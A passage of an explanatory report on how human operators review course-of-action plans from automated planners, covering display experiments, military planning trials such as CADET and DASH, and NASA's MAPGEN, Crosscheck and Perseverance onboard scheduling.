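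Their test used the first version and didn't involve choosing a route. The ten laboratory employees saw one route at a time and guessed whether the planner had prioritized ease of movement, electronic threats, physical threats or all threats. They did this 44 times with a map alone, then 44 times with the same routes and the Comparator Display. Nine of the ten improved, and the average improvement was 15.9% (d = 1.34), short of the project's 25% target. Because everyone used the map alone first, practice may explain some of the gain.

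### Timelines and ranges of outcomes

A timeline shows the order of events, waits, deadlines and overlapping tasks, all of which totals for time and fuel leave out. COAs are easiest to compare when their timelines are stacked on a shared time axis.

Timelines also show when the operator will be busiest. *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee) considers what happens when critical tasks for several vehicles coincide. A plan that is efficient for the aircraft may still require one person to approve two weapon launches in the same minute, which neither a map nor a total mission time would show.

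All these formats usually show one forecast per COA. If the planner simulates each COA many times under different conditions, the interface can show the range of results instead, commonly as a box plot. The box covers the middle half of the results, a line marks the median, and thinner lines extend towards the extremes.

Suppose a vehicle must arrive within 80 minutes. On the coastal route, its median time is 60 minutes and the box in the box plot spans 50 to 90. On the inland route, the median is 70, the box spans 67 to 73, and the slowest run takes 78. At least a quarter of the coastal runs miss the deadline and none of the inland runs do, but a table of median times alone would make the coastal route look better.

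Mark Pfaff and colleagues call such a picture the "decision space" because it shows how the options might turn out, whereas most displays show facts about the situation. They use "option awareness" to mean understanding how desirable the available options are. Medical Xpress' *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'* (2013) reports that this approach can make decisions faster, more accurate and more confident. The work was on emergency response, so its results may not apply to missions against an opponent who adapts.

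Separate box plots can make two options look more alike than they are. If both routes face the same headwind in each run, their boxes may overlap almost completely even though one route is faster every time. Plotting the difference between the routes in each run would show this. Box plots cannot show the effect of a condition that the simulator left out.

An average can also hide what happens when a plan branches, for example when a drone returns early if it finds nothing. *Communicating Branching Plans for Human-Agent Decision Making* describes a tool that works out every branch, picks a few runs that differ as much as possible, and shows them in three dimensions. A user study comparing ways of presenting the runs supported this approach.

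### One, four or eight options?

Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) tested how many COAs to show in an experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory. Participants completed a series of tasks and tried to score as many points as possible in a set time. Each task had eight possible COAs, each with a number of points, a time, a fuel cost and a chance of detection. A parallel coordinates plot showed one of four selections:

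- the COA with the most points
- the four COAs with the most points
- four COAs that were each best on one measure
- all eight.

The single COA worked significantly less well than the other three selections, in both the objective results and participants' opinions, and none of those three was clearly best. In every condition, participants could look up the details of all eight COAs and had no time limit, which may have hidden some differences. The eight COAs were also balanced so that none was clearly the right answer.

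#### The second experiment

The team then repeated the comparison with a time limit and two agents that ranked the COAs. Agent A considered points, time, fuel and detection. Agent B ignored detection, and participants knew this. The twelve participants, aged 19 to 51, worked at a US Air Force base.

Participants had 30 seconds to choose a course of action (COA) for each task, and lost 25 simulated minutes if they ran out of time. The plot showed the agent's first choice, its top four or all eight COAs. A line of text always gave the agent's recommendation, and participants could hover over the screen to see the figures for COAs that weren't plotted. Each participant completed two trials with each combination of agent and display.

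The effect sizes below are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data. Researchers usually call values above 0.8 large.

| Measure | Result | d |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Four COAs faster than one | 6.42 |
| Response time | Four COAs faster than eight | 2.10 |
| Response time | Eight COAs faster than one | 2.08 |
| Score, agent B | Four COAs better than one | 1.35 |
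| Detections, agent A | Eight COAs worse than one | 1.69 |
| Detections, agent A | Eight COAs worse than four | 1.13 |

People were slower when shown a single COA because they kept hovering to find out about the others, and they also rated the workload higher. They were only about three seconds faster with four COAs than with eight, a difference the team conceded may not matter in practice. The two displays produced similar scores.

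The result for detections is odd, since the researchers had expected more of them with agent B, which ignored the risk. They suggest that knowing agent B ignored the risk made participants more careful, while eight lines on the plot created clutter. But both agents' eight-COA displays contained the same options, so clutter alone can't explain why the problem appeared with agent A. Chance may have played a part, because after each choice the software drew a random number to decide whether the enemy detected the vehicle. A participant could therefore take small risks and still be detected. The risk participants accepted would have been a fairer measure than the number of detections.

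Participants chose the agent's recommended COA only about 35% of the time. Picking at random from eight would match it 12.5% of the time, so some of those matches may be coincidences. Several people said they didn't trust either agent, and some thought agent A gave too much weight to fuel. Their instructions made points, detection, fuel and speed of choice equally important without saying how to trade one for another, so many choices had no correct answer, and participants weren't necessarily wrong to reject the recommendation.

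In two extra trials without a time limit, participants could switch between displays. They chose the single-COA display only once. They used the four-COA display more with agent A and the eight-COA display more with agent B, perhaps to check for options that an incomplete agent had ranked too low. Nine of the twelve liked being able to switch. A shortlist with a button for the full set would suit both groups.

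The effects were large enough to make it fairly convincing that one COA was too few for this task. But with twelve participants, the exact size of the effects is uncertain, and the study could easily have missed smaller differences between four and eight COAs. The tasks had names like "Task 1", and the COAs were sets of numbers that weren't tied to a map or mission. Reading four real plans, each with routes and timings for several units, would take much longer than reading four lines of numbers.

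### Four good options or four different ones?

The four COAs with the best scores may be nearly the same COA. Suppose a planner gives its best interception route a score of 100, where lower is better, and gives three small variations 101, 101 and 102. All four use a corridor to the north. A southern route scores 106, and sending an aircraft from the carrier scores 109. An operator shown only the top four would have no real choice, and all four would fail if a storm that the planner doesn't know about closed the corridor.

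In 1990, Brill, Flach, Hopkins and Ranjithan described a different approach, called modeling to generate alternatives, for problems that a model can describe only in part. The plan that scores best in an incomplete model may not be best in reality, so the software looks for a few plans that all achieve the goal well enough but differ from each other as much as possible. The operator then judges them on whatever the model leaves out.

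One way to write this is

$$\max_p \; D(p, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(p) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,J^*$$

Here $J^*$ is the lowest cost the planner has found, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how far an alternative's cost may exceed it. $D(p,P)$ measures how different a new plan $p$ is from the plans $P$ already on the list. The planner starts the list with its best plan, then repeatedly adds the most different plan within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, it could offer the northern route, the carrier's aircraft and the southern route, and skip the three variations.

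Showing plans that are not on the Pareto front can let the operator consider factors that the measures leave out. The carrier's aircraft might arrive later and with less fuel than the one on patrol, so the patrol aircraft dominates it on both measures. But the carrier's aircraft might have a much more experienced pilot. A display that showed only the Pareto front would remove that option before the operator could take the pilot's experience into account.

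The designers have to decide what counts as different. Two routes can be far apart on a map yet depend on the same tanker, so both fail if it breaks down. Variety can also lead to worse choices. If the formula covers everything that matters, an operator who picks one of the extra options may get a result up to 10% worse.

Behymer and colleagues' first experiment compared something close to these two approaches. Four COAs that were each best on one measure did no better overall than the four with the most points. But participants could already see the measures on which those COAs differed, and the experiment included no hidden factor, such as a storm or a pilot's experience, that would have made variety useful.

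A language model asked for four plans may also produce near copies, describing one idea in four ways. The repetition can be harder to notice in four confidently worded paragraphs than in four lines on a map. Software could check for near copies by comparing the plans' units, places and times rather than their wording. None of the display experiments described here used plans from a language model, and the 2024 test of COA-GPT didn't involve choosing among several plans.

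### The case for testing one option at a time

The psychologist Gary Klein has argued that experienced people seldom compare options side by side. They recognise a situation as a familiar type, and a workable response comes to mind. They imagine carrying it out, and if they see a problem, they adjust it or move on to the next idea. They stop at the first one that works.

His best-known evidence comes from interviews in the 1980s with 26 experienced fireground commanders about difficult incidents. He and his colleagues examined 156 decisions and found any sign of side-by-side comparison of options in fewer than 12%. In more than 80%, the commander recognised the situation and knew what to do. On this view, showing an operator four COAs may interrupt a method that works and take up time the operator needs to think one plan through.

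St. John and colleagues treat a similar habit as a weakness that software can correct. Both views can be right, because a person's first idea is more likely to be good if they have handled many similar cases. A fire captain may have attended hundreds of house fires, but few people have inspected a damaged satellite from 20 metres away.

The two bodies of evidence hardly overlap. Klein's commanders were experts in real emergencies, but they described past events from memory and may have forgotten options they considered briefly. The interviews also can't show whether comparing more options would have led to better decisions. The commanders had to think of every option themselves, whereas a planner supplies options with almost no effort from the user.

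The Air Force participants, however, could not rely on recognition, because "Task 1" resembled no situation they had met before. Comparing numbers was their only sensible method. The single-COA display also differed from what Klein described, because a fire commander knows why an idea came to mind, whereas the participants had to decide whether to believe an agent's choice. The Air Force team accepted that one COA might be better in a busier setting or under tighter time limits.

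A display for experienced operators could show one COA in depth, including its route, timeline and the conditions that would make it fail, and keep the alternatives one click away. It could also let operators enter their own first idea and compare its score with the planner's.

Roth and Schulte tested several levels of support with military pilots in a helicopter simulator. The pilots had to decide whether to fit another user's request for a shared unmanned aircraft into their own mission. A planning agent gave no help, listed several solutions without ranking them, helped the pilots select one, or proposed one. More automation improved performance but reduced the pilots' awareness of the situation. A pilot who accepts a good proposal quickly may therefore be less prepared to change it when something goes wrong.

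## What have military trials shown about the speed and quality of the plans?

Military trials have often measured how fast planners work. They have measured the quality of the plans less often, usually by asking officers to rate them. Quality data are needed to judge whether operators trust a planner too much or too little, because an operator who accepts 95% of its courses of action may be too trusting or too suspicious, depending on how many of them are good.

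### CADET and the nine judges

In the early 2000s, the US Army backed one of the more careful comparisons, involving CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool. CADET used rules drawn from officers' knowledge and no machine learning. A commander supplied the basic COA as a sketch and a short statement containing 2 to 20 high-level tasks. In about 20 seconds, CADET expanded these into as many as 500 detailed actions, with routes, supplies, likely enemy reactions and estimated losses. It showed the result as a synchronization matrix, a table with a column for each time period and a row for each function, such as manoeuvre or logistics.

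In the test described in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), the team ran CADET on the COAs from five brigade attacks in past Army exercises, for which they still had the staffs' handwritten matrices. A retired officer then edited CADET's output, changing or deleting no more than 2–3% of the entries. Nine Army and Marine officers, most of them on active duty, each graded four plans without knowing how they had been produced. To further hide the plans' origins, the team added spelling mistakes to copies of CADET's matrices and tidied up copies of the staffs' matrices.

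On a ten-point scale where 5 meant typical Army quality, CADET averaged 4.2 and the staffs 4.4. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) adds that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. Nine judges graded four plans each, giving 36 gradings, or about 18 per side, and the standard deviation was about 2 points. With that much scatter, the true difference could easily be a point in either direction. The test makes a very large gap unlikely, but it doesn't show that the plans were equally good.

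Appearance may have mattered more than who wrote the plan. Undisguised, CADET's plans averaged 4.4 and the staffs' plans 3.9. Given the overall averages, the staffs' plans must have scored about a point higher after the team tidied them without changing the content. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to be wary of ratings from judges who can see which plans came from software.

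CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, nearly all of it the 20 minutes the retired officer spent reviewing and editing. The team had no record of the staffs' actual hours, but people who knew similar exercises estimated that their plans took about 16 person-hours. That makes CADET about 40 times faster, not counting the time to enter the sketch and statement.

The judges' approval may also be partly due to an earlier change to CADET. Ground and colleagues had changed its formula for battle losses because the results didn't match what officers expected, so officers might find the plans plausible whether or not the estimates were right. This test never ran the plans against an opponent, even in simulation.

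*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) reports a more realistic trial of ICCES, a set of planning aids that included CADET. Two teams of eight Army officers did the same planning, one by hand and one with the software. The software team finished much faster, and its products were of comparable quality. Rasch and colleagues say the trial dispelled concerns that such tools would harm the creative side of command, but one team per method is weak evidence for this, since the teams may have differed in ability.

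CADET's users had some trouble reading its matrices, even though the format was familiar. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for a person's own thinking but poorly for presenting someone else's. Operators overseeing such a system will struggle to find mistakes in a plan they can't follow.

### The DASH experiments of 2025

In 2025, the US Air Force held three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers, mostly from industry, built planning tools and tried them with serving military operators in simulated battles in Las Vegas. The Air Force hasn't said how each tool worked. Its officials discussed the risk of hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) from large language models, so some of the tools may have used such models.

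| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Find possible and permitted actions, such as a strike or a rescue | Baseline | A seventh of the decision time, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2 | Match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options |
| DASH 3 | Build a COA with routes, timing and supporting forces | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

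The DASH 1 figures come from Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an article by an Air Force public affairs office. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that a US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without the new tools, then a similar one with them, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The seven-fold figure is still useful because it covers the whole team's decision, not just the software's running time.

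The officer in charge said the machines' errors were "on par with human error." If he meant that the error rate was the same, machines that produced three times as many valid solutions would also have produced about three times as many bad ones.

#### DASH 2 and the unsuitable weapons

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in DASH 2 two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also describes the software as on par with people in accuracy. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid during the experiment, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that share to over 90%.

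Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran DASH, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable COAs" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor being proposed for a target under cloud. An operator could easily miss that mistake if the screen showed the weapon's range and availability but not the weather. Claude thought the two-week sprint left too little time to build in checks.

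The published counts are also hard to reconcile. Claude's figures, ten options against three, give a ratio of just over three, while the official figure is 30 times more options than human-only teams produced. One may cover a single problem and the other the whole session, but the Air Force hasn't published the data needed to confirm this.

### DASH 3 and the 97% rating

DASH 3 produced the most impressive comparison. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's COAs were "viable and tactically valid", against 48% of those made by people. US, Canadian and British operators took part, and the problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship.

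The Air Force rated the COAs itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Neither account specifies who the judges were, what criteria they used, how many COAs they rated, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which COAs came from software. CADET's judges disagreed considerably about the same plans, so a different panel might have given DASH 3 quite different percentages.

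#### Why the people were at a disadvantage

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, told Breaking Defense that his team had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew the Air Force's air operations, but the problems also involved domains such as space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare capabilities. The team gave participants an hour and pressed them to decide quickly.

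The equipment was also unfamiliar. Operators normally use classified networks with real performance data, but the experiment used unclassified approximations so that civilian companies could take part. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included tables of missiles and jammers. People often forgot or misremembered details that the best tools retained.

The company behind the top tool had also prepared the briefing for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages. A staff could reasonably do the same before a real operation. But the 97% comes from a test on inputs that the developers had worked on extensively, and it may not hold when information arrives late or in an unexpected format.

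The result still has some value, because real crises can be unfamiliar and stressful, and software that handles them well would be useful. But the comparison is much weaker evidence of how the tools would perform against an experienced crew planning a familiar mission with its own equipment.

#### The best tool against people in general

Breaking Defense counts six tools in the experiment. The Air Force published the rating of the best one and compared it with a single figure for human performance. Picking the best tool after seeing the results favours the software in that comparison, even if all the tools are equally good.

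Suppose six tools each produce viable COAs 85% of the time, and judges rate 30 COAs from each. Some tools will score above 85% by chance, and the highest of the six scores will be about 93% on average. These numbers are invented, and 97% may well be a fair estimate for the winning tool. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew. An independent second test of the winner would also help.

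#### What "viable" leaves out

A viability rating only sorts COAs into acceptable and unacceptable, so it doesn't measure whether the software's acceptable COAs were as good as the best human ones. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", meaning useful starting points that needed more work. A COA could presumably be rated viable and still need that work.

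The experiment also didn't fully test the effects of weather, the factor behind General Claude's example. The simulation couldn't represent weather properly, so people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but a plan can be based entirely on correct facts and still fail to account for weather.

Ohlund also said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Generating COAs is one of 13 steps in his team's model of how to produce an executable plan, so saving 18 minutes on that step doesn't show how much faster the whole process would be.

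A search in October 2026 found no viability ratings from two more recent experiments. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a follow-up experiment. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes an experiment in which a member of the Space Force led a crew that included Air Force battle managers, and researchers collected workload data. Competing tools ran inside one government-owned test system, which should make them easier to compare fairly.

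### How long would an operator have to review each option?

In DASH 2, 6,000 solutions to 20 problems works out at 300 solutions per problem. If one operator reviewed them all in the hour it took to generate them, the time for each would be

$$\frac{3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{6{,}000 \text{ solutions}} = 0.6 \text{ seconds}$$

Ten operators sharing the work would have 6 seconds for each solution. At a more realistic 30 seconds each, one operator would need 50 hours. The software therefore has to cut the list before anyone sees it:

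| Options the operator reviews | Total in the hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6,000 | 0.6 seconds |
| Ten per problem | 200 | 18 seconds |
| Four per problem | 80 | 45 seconds |
| One per problem | 20 | 3 minutes |

Even three minutes could be too short to check a complicated plan. The officer who checked CADET's plans spent about 20 minutes on each, though those plans had far more parts than a match between a weapon and a target.

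A short list makes review possible but gives the ranking formula much more influence. If the formula ignores cloud, the top four options may all be infrared weapons, while a suitable radar-guided one is ranked fortieth. The operator could reject all four without knowing that a better option exists. Generating another thousand solutions wouldn't help unless the ranking improved or the operator could search the full list, for example for weapons that work through cloud.

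Review also reduces the time saved. If an operator in DASH 3 needed nine minutes to check a COA that the software had produced in one, the total would be ten minutes instead of 19. That is still an improvement, but a much smaller one than the generation times suggest. The same caution applies to the claim in the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* that COA-GPT can cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

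### Did the operators catch the bad plans?

The published results from CADET, ICCES and the three DASH experiments don't show how many bad plans the operators caught. CADET's reviewer changed a few entries in each plan, but Kott and colleagues don't report whether the changes fixed the errors that mattered. In DASH 2, Air Force researchers collected data on operators' performance and workload, but the public summary doesn't include a count of the bad plans caught.

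Henley writes that operators' trust in the tools grew steadily during DASH 3, and supports this with participants' comments. More trust would be justified in a tool that is right 97% of the time, but it would be a problem if trust grew just as much in the weaker tools. The Air Force hasn't published trust or viability figures for each tool, so it's unclear whether that happened.

The best tool would also be hard to test for this. If 97% of its COAs were sound, an operator who reviewed one COA for each of 20 problems would have a better than even chance of seeing no bad ones during the hour. Researchers would have to plant some bad COAs or run much longer sessions.

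The people checking the software's plans may be the same operators who struggled to make their own. Fewer than half of the human COAs in DASH 3 were viable, and whatever the operators forgot or didn't know while planning could also keep them from noticing a mistake in the software's plan. Checking a plan may well be easier than making one, but the experiment didn't measure the difference.

### Thunderforge and the 36% claim

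Thunderforge supplies AI planning agents to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. It is a program of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, and Scale AI is one of the companies building it. In October 2026, *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, relayed a Breaking Defense claim that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent testing, with output at least as good as that of control groups. It attributed the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

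The same figure appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page where readers can get an eBook in exchange for their contact details. That page doesn't identify the test either. A limited search didn't find the test report, so for now the public evidence is the vendor's own account. The test may well have been independent, but outsiders can't check who took part, how many teams there were, what the control groups used or who judged the output.

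The claim is also broader on Scale AI's page. *Media Monitor* applies the 36% to mission analysis, one stage of planning, while Scale AI's page applies it to "strategic and operational planning time" in general. If mission analysis takes a quarter of planning time, making it 36% shorter saves only 9% of the total.

Scale AI's earlier description of Thunderforge reads like a plan for future work. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test COAs. Such simulations might improve plans by exposing weak assumptions before anyone acts on them, but faster mission analysis wouldn't show that the plans had improved.

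### Operational use in 2026

According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude for targeting during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude ran within Palantir's Maven Smart System and helped to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The article is a commentary and takes this figure from a Washington Post report. It also cites Pentagon data for the total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

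A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer because many people can work at once. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had almost 29 minutes for each target. A target also isn't a complete course of action.

A search in October 2026 found no public account of how the screen presented these targets, what evidence it showed beside them, how long people spent checking each one or how many they refused. The number of targets shows the pace of the work but not the quality of the targets. Many approvals could mean either that the targets were good or that the checks were weak.

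*Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes a system, announced in June, that continuously scans intelligence and gives commanders decision options within seconds. People are to keep authority over targeting. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) covers what appears to be the same system and notes continuing concerns about how to govern such agents. The announcement promised rigorous testing, so it shows what the Pentagon intends rather than how well the system works. Agent Network is one of the department's "pace-setting projects", and Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of these projects and had said nothing about their status.

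Operators may also have to keep adjusting to new software. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of advanced AI models on its most highly classified networks to eight. Its strategy also calls for adopting new models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry warn that this leaves little time to find out how a model fails. An operator might spend months learning that one model tends to overlook the weather, then get a replacement that handles weather well but makes a different mistake.

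## How have space mission teams worked with automated planners?

Mars rover planners usually have hours to check a day's plan, whereas each DASH 2 tool generated more than one option a second. Rover planners need those hours because they can't step in once the plan is running. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes each way.

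Satellites near Earth can respond almost immediately, but only while they are in view of a ground station. According to Eddy and Kochenderfer, a satellite in low orbit goes a few hours on average between contacts, and a chance to photograph a particular place lasts only minutes or seconds. A satellite with 1,000 places to photograph typically gets 2,000 to 4,000 of these chances a day. The operator has to send a schedule in advance for the satellite to follow on its own.

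Power is also limited. Keeping the computer awake on NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, uses more energy than the rover's power source produces, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. Breitfeld and colleagues simulated a satellite with a similar shortage. Each measurement used 5% of the battery and each time step restored 1%, so the sensor had to stay off about 80% of the time.

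A mistake can also end the mission. NASA launched the DART spacecraft in 2005 to show that it could approach a satellite without human help. Hobbs and colleagues recount that it collided with the satellite after a series of faults.

### MAPGEN and the daily plan

In January 2004, NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars. Each rover needed a new plan every sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The team on Earth had 19.5 hours to read the latest data, agree on scientific goals, build and approve a plan, turn it into commands and check them. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the software that helped the team build the plan. MAPGEN was a constraint-based planner and used no machine learning.

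Scientists deliberately asked for more observations than the rover could make, so that none of its time or energy went unused, and gave their requests priorities. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner then used MAPGEN to fit in as many as possible. The constraints came from three places:

| Constraint | Who set it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flight rules | Engineers, in the planner's model | Don't move the arm while driving |
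| Daily constraints | Scientists' requests, entered in a separate editor | Measure the haze at least 30 minutes apart |
| Ordering decisions | The planner, during its search | Use the arm first, then drive |

Operators could drag activities along a timeline while the software kept the plan valid. In an invented example, haze measurement B must start at least 30 minutes after measurement A. A may start between 10:00 and 12:00, and B must start by 12:15. If $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the start times, then

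$$t_B \ge t_A + 30\text{ min} \quad \text{and} \quad t_B \le 12{:}15, \quad \text{so} \quad t_A \le 11{:}45$$

If a plan has activity A at 10:00 and activity B at 10:30, dragging A to 11:00 moves B to 11:30. The operator cannot drag A past 11:45, even though A's own window runs until noon. MAPGEN's builders called this a constrained move.

The planner also kept its ordering decisions when an operator moved an activity. If it had put the arm work before the drive, dragging the arm work later pushed the drive later too. An operator who wanted to drive first could use a "super-move", which suspended the ordering decisions until the move was complete.

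Many timetables can satisfy the same constraints. After each change, MAPGEN showed the one closest to the operator's previous timetable. Otherwise, adding a single photograph might have rearranged a whole day that the operator had already checked.

#### Why operators rarely pressed "plan all"

MAPGEN offered three levels of automation. "Plan all" built a complete plan from the requests. "Plan selected goals" fitted a few chosen observations into the existing plan. "Place selected goals" put one activity as close as possible to a time the operator picked.

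"Plan all" produced plans with nearly as many observations as possible, but operators rarely used it. They had to explain and defend the plan at an approval meeting with scientists and mission specialists, and the automatic plans had no easily explained structure. The plans also ignored preferences missing from the model, such as which observations would be easiest to give up. Operators preferred to add a few observations at a time because they understood the result better and had a complete plan ready at almost any moment.

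This evidence is useful because the operators were working on a real mission. The score left out things they cared about, so their rejection of high-scoring plans was not simply undertrust. Bresina and colleagues don't report how often operators used each command, and they don't compare the finished plans, so it is unknown how much science, if any, was lost by using the slower method.

#### What its builders wanted to fix

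Bresina and colleagues thought the clearest lesson was that MAPGEN needed better explanations, especially of why it couldn't do something. When an activity didn't fit, the software could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints. Operators found these lists useful when editing constraints, but during planning a list could run to hundreds of items, and only the developers used it. The team later found ways to shorten the lists, typically by a factor of ten, but that could still leave dozens of items for someone working under time pressure.

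MAPGEN also stopped trying to place an activity if the search took more effort than the activity's priority allowed. This kept the software responsive, but an activity missing from the plan might have been impossible to fit or just hard to fit.

Operators had no good way to state preferences. They could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but couldn't specify that noon was best. They could get closer to noon by repeatedly tightening the window, but this took too long. They also wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging a plan, and to lock part of the plan against changes. Bresina and colleagues wanted the software to answer questions such as what to drop so the rover could drive further, and to offer qualitatively different plans.

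Even so, *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina, 2007) reports that both rovers' teams were still using MAPGEN after more than two years. Lessons from MAPGEN also influenced the design of the planning software for the next rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory.

### Crosscheck and the activity that didn't fit

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built a ground scheduler called Copilot for the Perseverance rover, and a tool called Crosscheck that explains Copilot's failures. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that both were part of the ground system by March 2021, a month after landing. At that stage, Copilot scheduled only the rover's sleep and equipment heating.

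Copilot schedules activities in order of priority, without machine learning. It finds a place for each and never moves one that it has already placed. JPL chose this simple method because the rover would later run the same algorithm itself, using only a share of its processor, several thousand times slower than a typical laptop would. But an early choice can block a later activity, and the final schedule doesn't show which choice blocked it.

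*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) explains how Crosscheck finds the point in the scheduling order at which an activity no longer fits. If the 40th activity in the order fails, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only the first half of the activities ahead of it. If the activity now fits, the point of failure is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. By repeatedly halving the list, Crosscheck finds the earliest point of failure in about six runs.

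Crosscheck then works out when each constraint would allow the activity to run, and looks for the smallest group of constraints with no usable time in common. Suppose a 30-minute observation must take place between 10:00 and 12:00, and must follow a drive that ends at 11:45. The camera is free all day. Each constraint leaves plenty of time by itself, but together the first two leave only

$$[10{:}00,\,12{:}00] \cap [11{:}45,\,18{:}00] = [11{:}45,\,12{:}00]$$

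which is 15 minutes too short. Crosscheck would name those two constraints and leave out the camera. This is far easier to act on than MAPGEN's lists. In realistic plans, the group has never had more than three constraints.

In 2020, Crosscheck named the constraints to relax, but explicit suggestions for how to relax them remained future work. The human planner still had to decide which ones to change. For example, scientists probably can't remove the need for a drive, but they may be able to extend an observation's window to 12:15 or move the drive earlier.

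#### When the problem is energy

Some activities have a usable time but would drain the battery too far. Because no single constraint causes this problem, Crosscheck lists everything that used energy up to a chosen moment, largest first. In one example, warming the equipment for driving accounted for more than half of the energy used, and warming the arm for most of the rest. A planner might move the drive to a warmer part of the day, when heating takes less time and energy.

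Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the list can mislead. It includes activities that ran before the battery last filled up, even though they can't have caused a later shortage. A planner could waste time moving them.

#### Did the explanations help?

JPL held weekly sessions in which the science planners built plans and diagnosed failures. Agrawal and colleagues say that in most cases users could clearly see from the notes on a failed activity what to change. Some needed more training because they didn't know terms such as "valid intervals". The sessions tested Crosscheck with its intended users, but its builders reported the results without counts, and nobody compared people who had the tool with people who didn't.

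Crosscheck also explains only why an activity is missing from the schedule. If scientists forget to state a constraint, Copilot may schedule an activity at a bad time and report no failure. Agrawal and colleagues think users can usually work out the missing constraint from the misplaced activity. That seems right once someone has noticed the activity, but people have little reason to look for mistakes in a schedule that seems full and tidy.

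### Letting the rover revise its own schedule

Before October 2023, people on Earth fixed the start time of each block of Perseverance's activities and left a margin in case the block ran long. On the earlier Curiosity rover, activities took an average of 28% less time than predicted, so the rover often sat idle. Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has had an onboard planner that can start the next activity early.

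Operators used to approve a timetable, but now they approve activities with time windows, priorities and dependencies, and the rover works out the timetable. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the rover had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols and run its scheduler 10,688 times, or about 28 times for each plan people sent.

JPL introduced the planner gradually. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a first test on Mars that lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities. A later test gave the planner control for a whole sol of real work. More than 150 staff attended over ten hours of training. For about six months after the planner's launch, an expert on it joined each shift.

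At first, the ground software also added constraints that kept activities in order and limited how far they could shift. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) say in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that the extra work was worthwhile because it built trust. JPL later lifted these restrictions, which let the rover reorder activities and add optional ones if it had time and energy to spare. Connell and colleagues found that earning trust and agreeing on the new process were often harder than developing the software.

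#### How it has fared

In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of the optional activities ran successfully and added about 7.7% to the planned work. The scientist involved in one observation wrote that "'optional' is our friend". The rover had filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, which suited the observation better.

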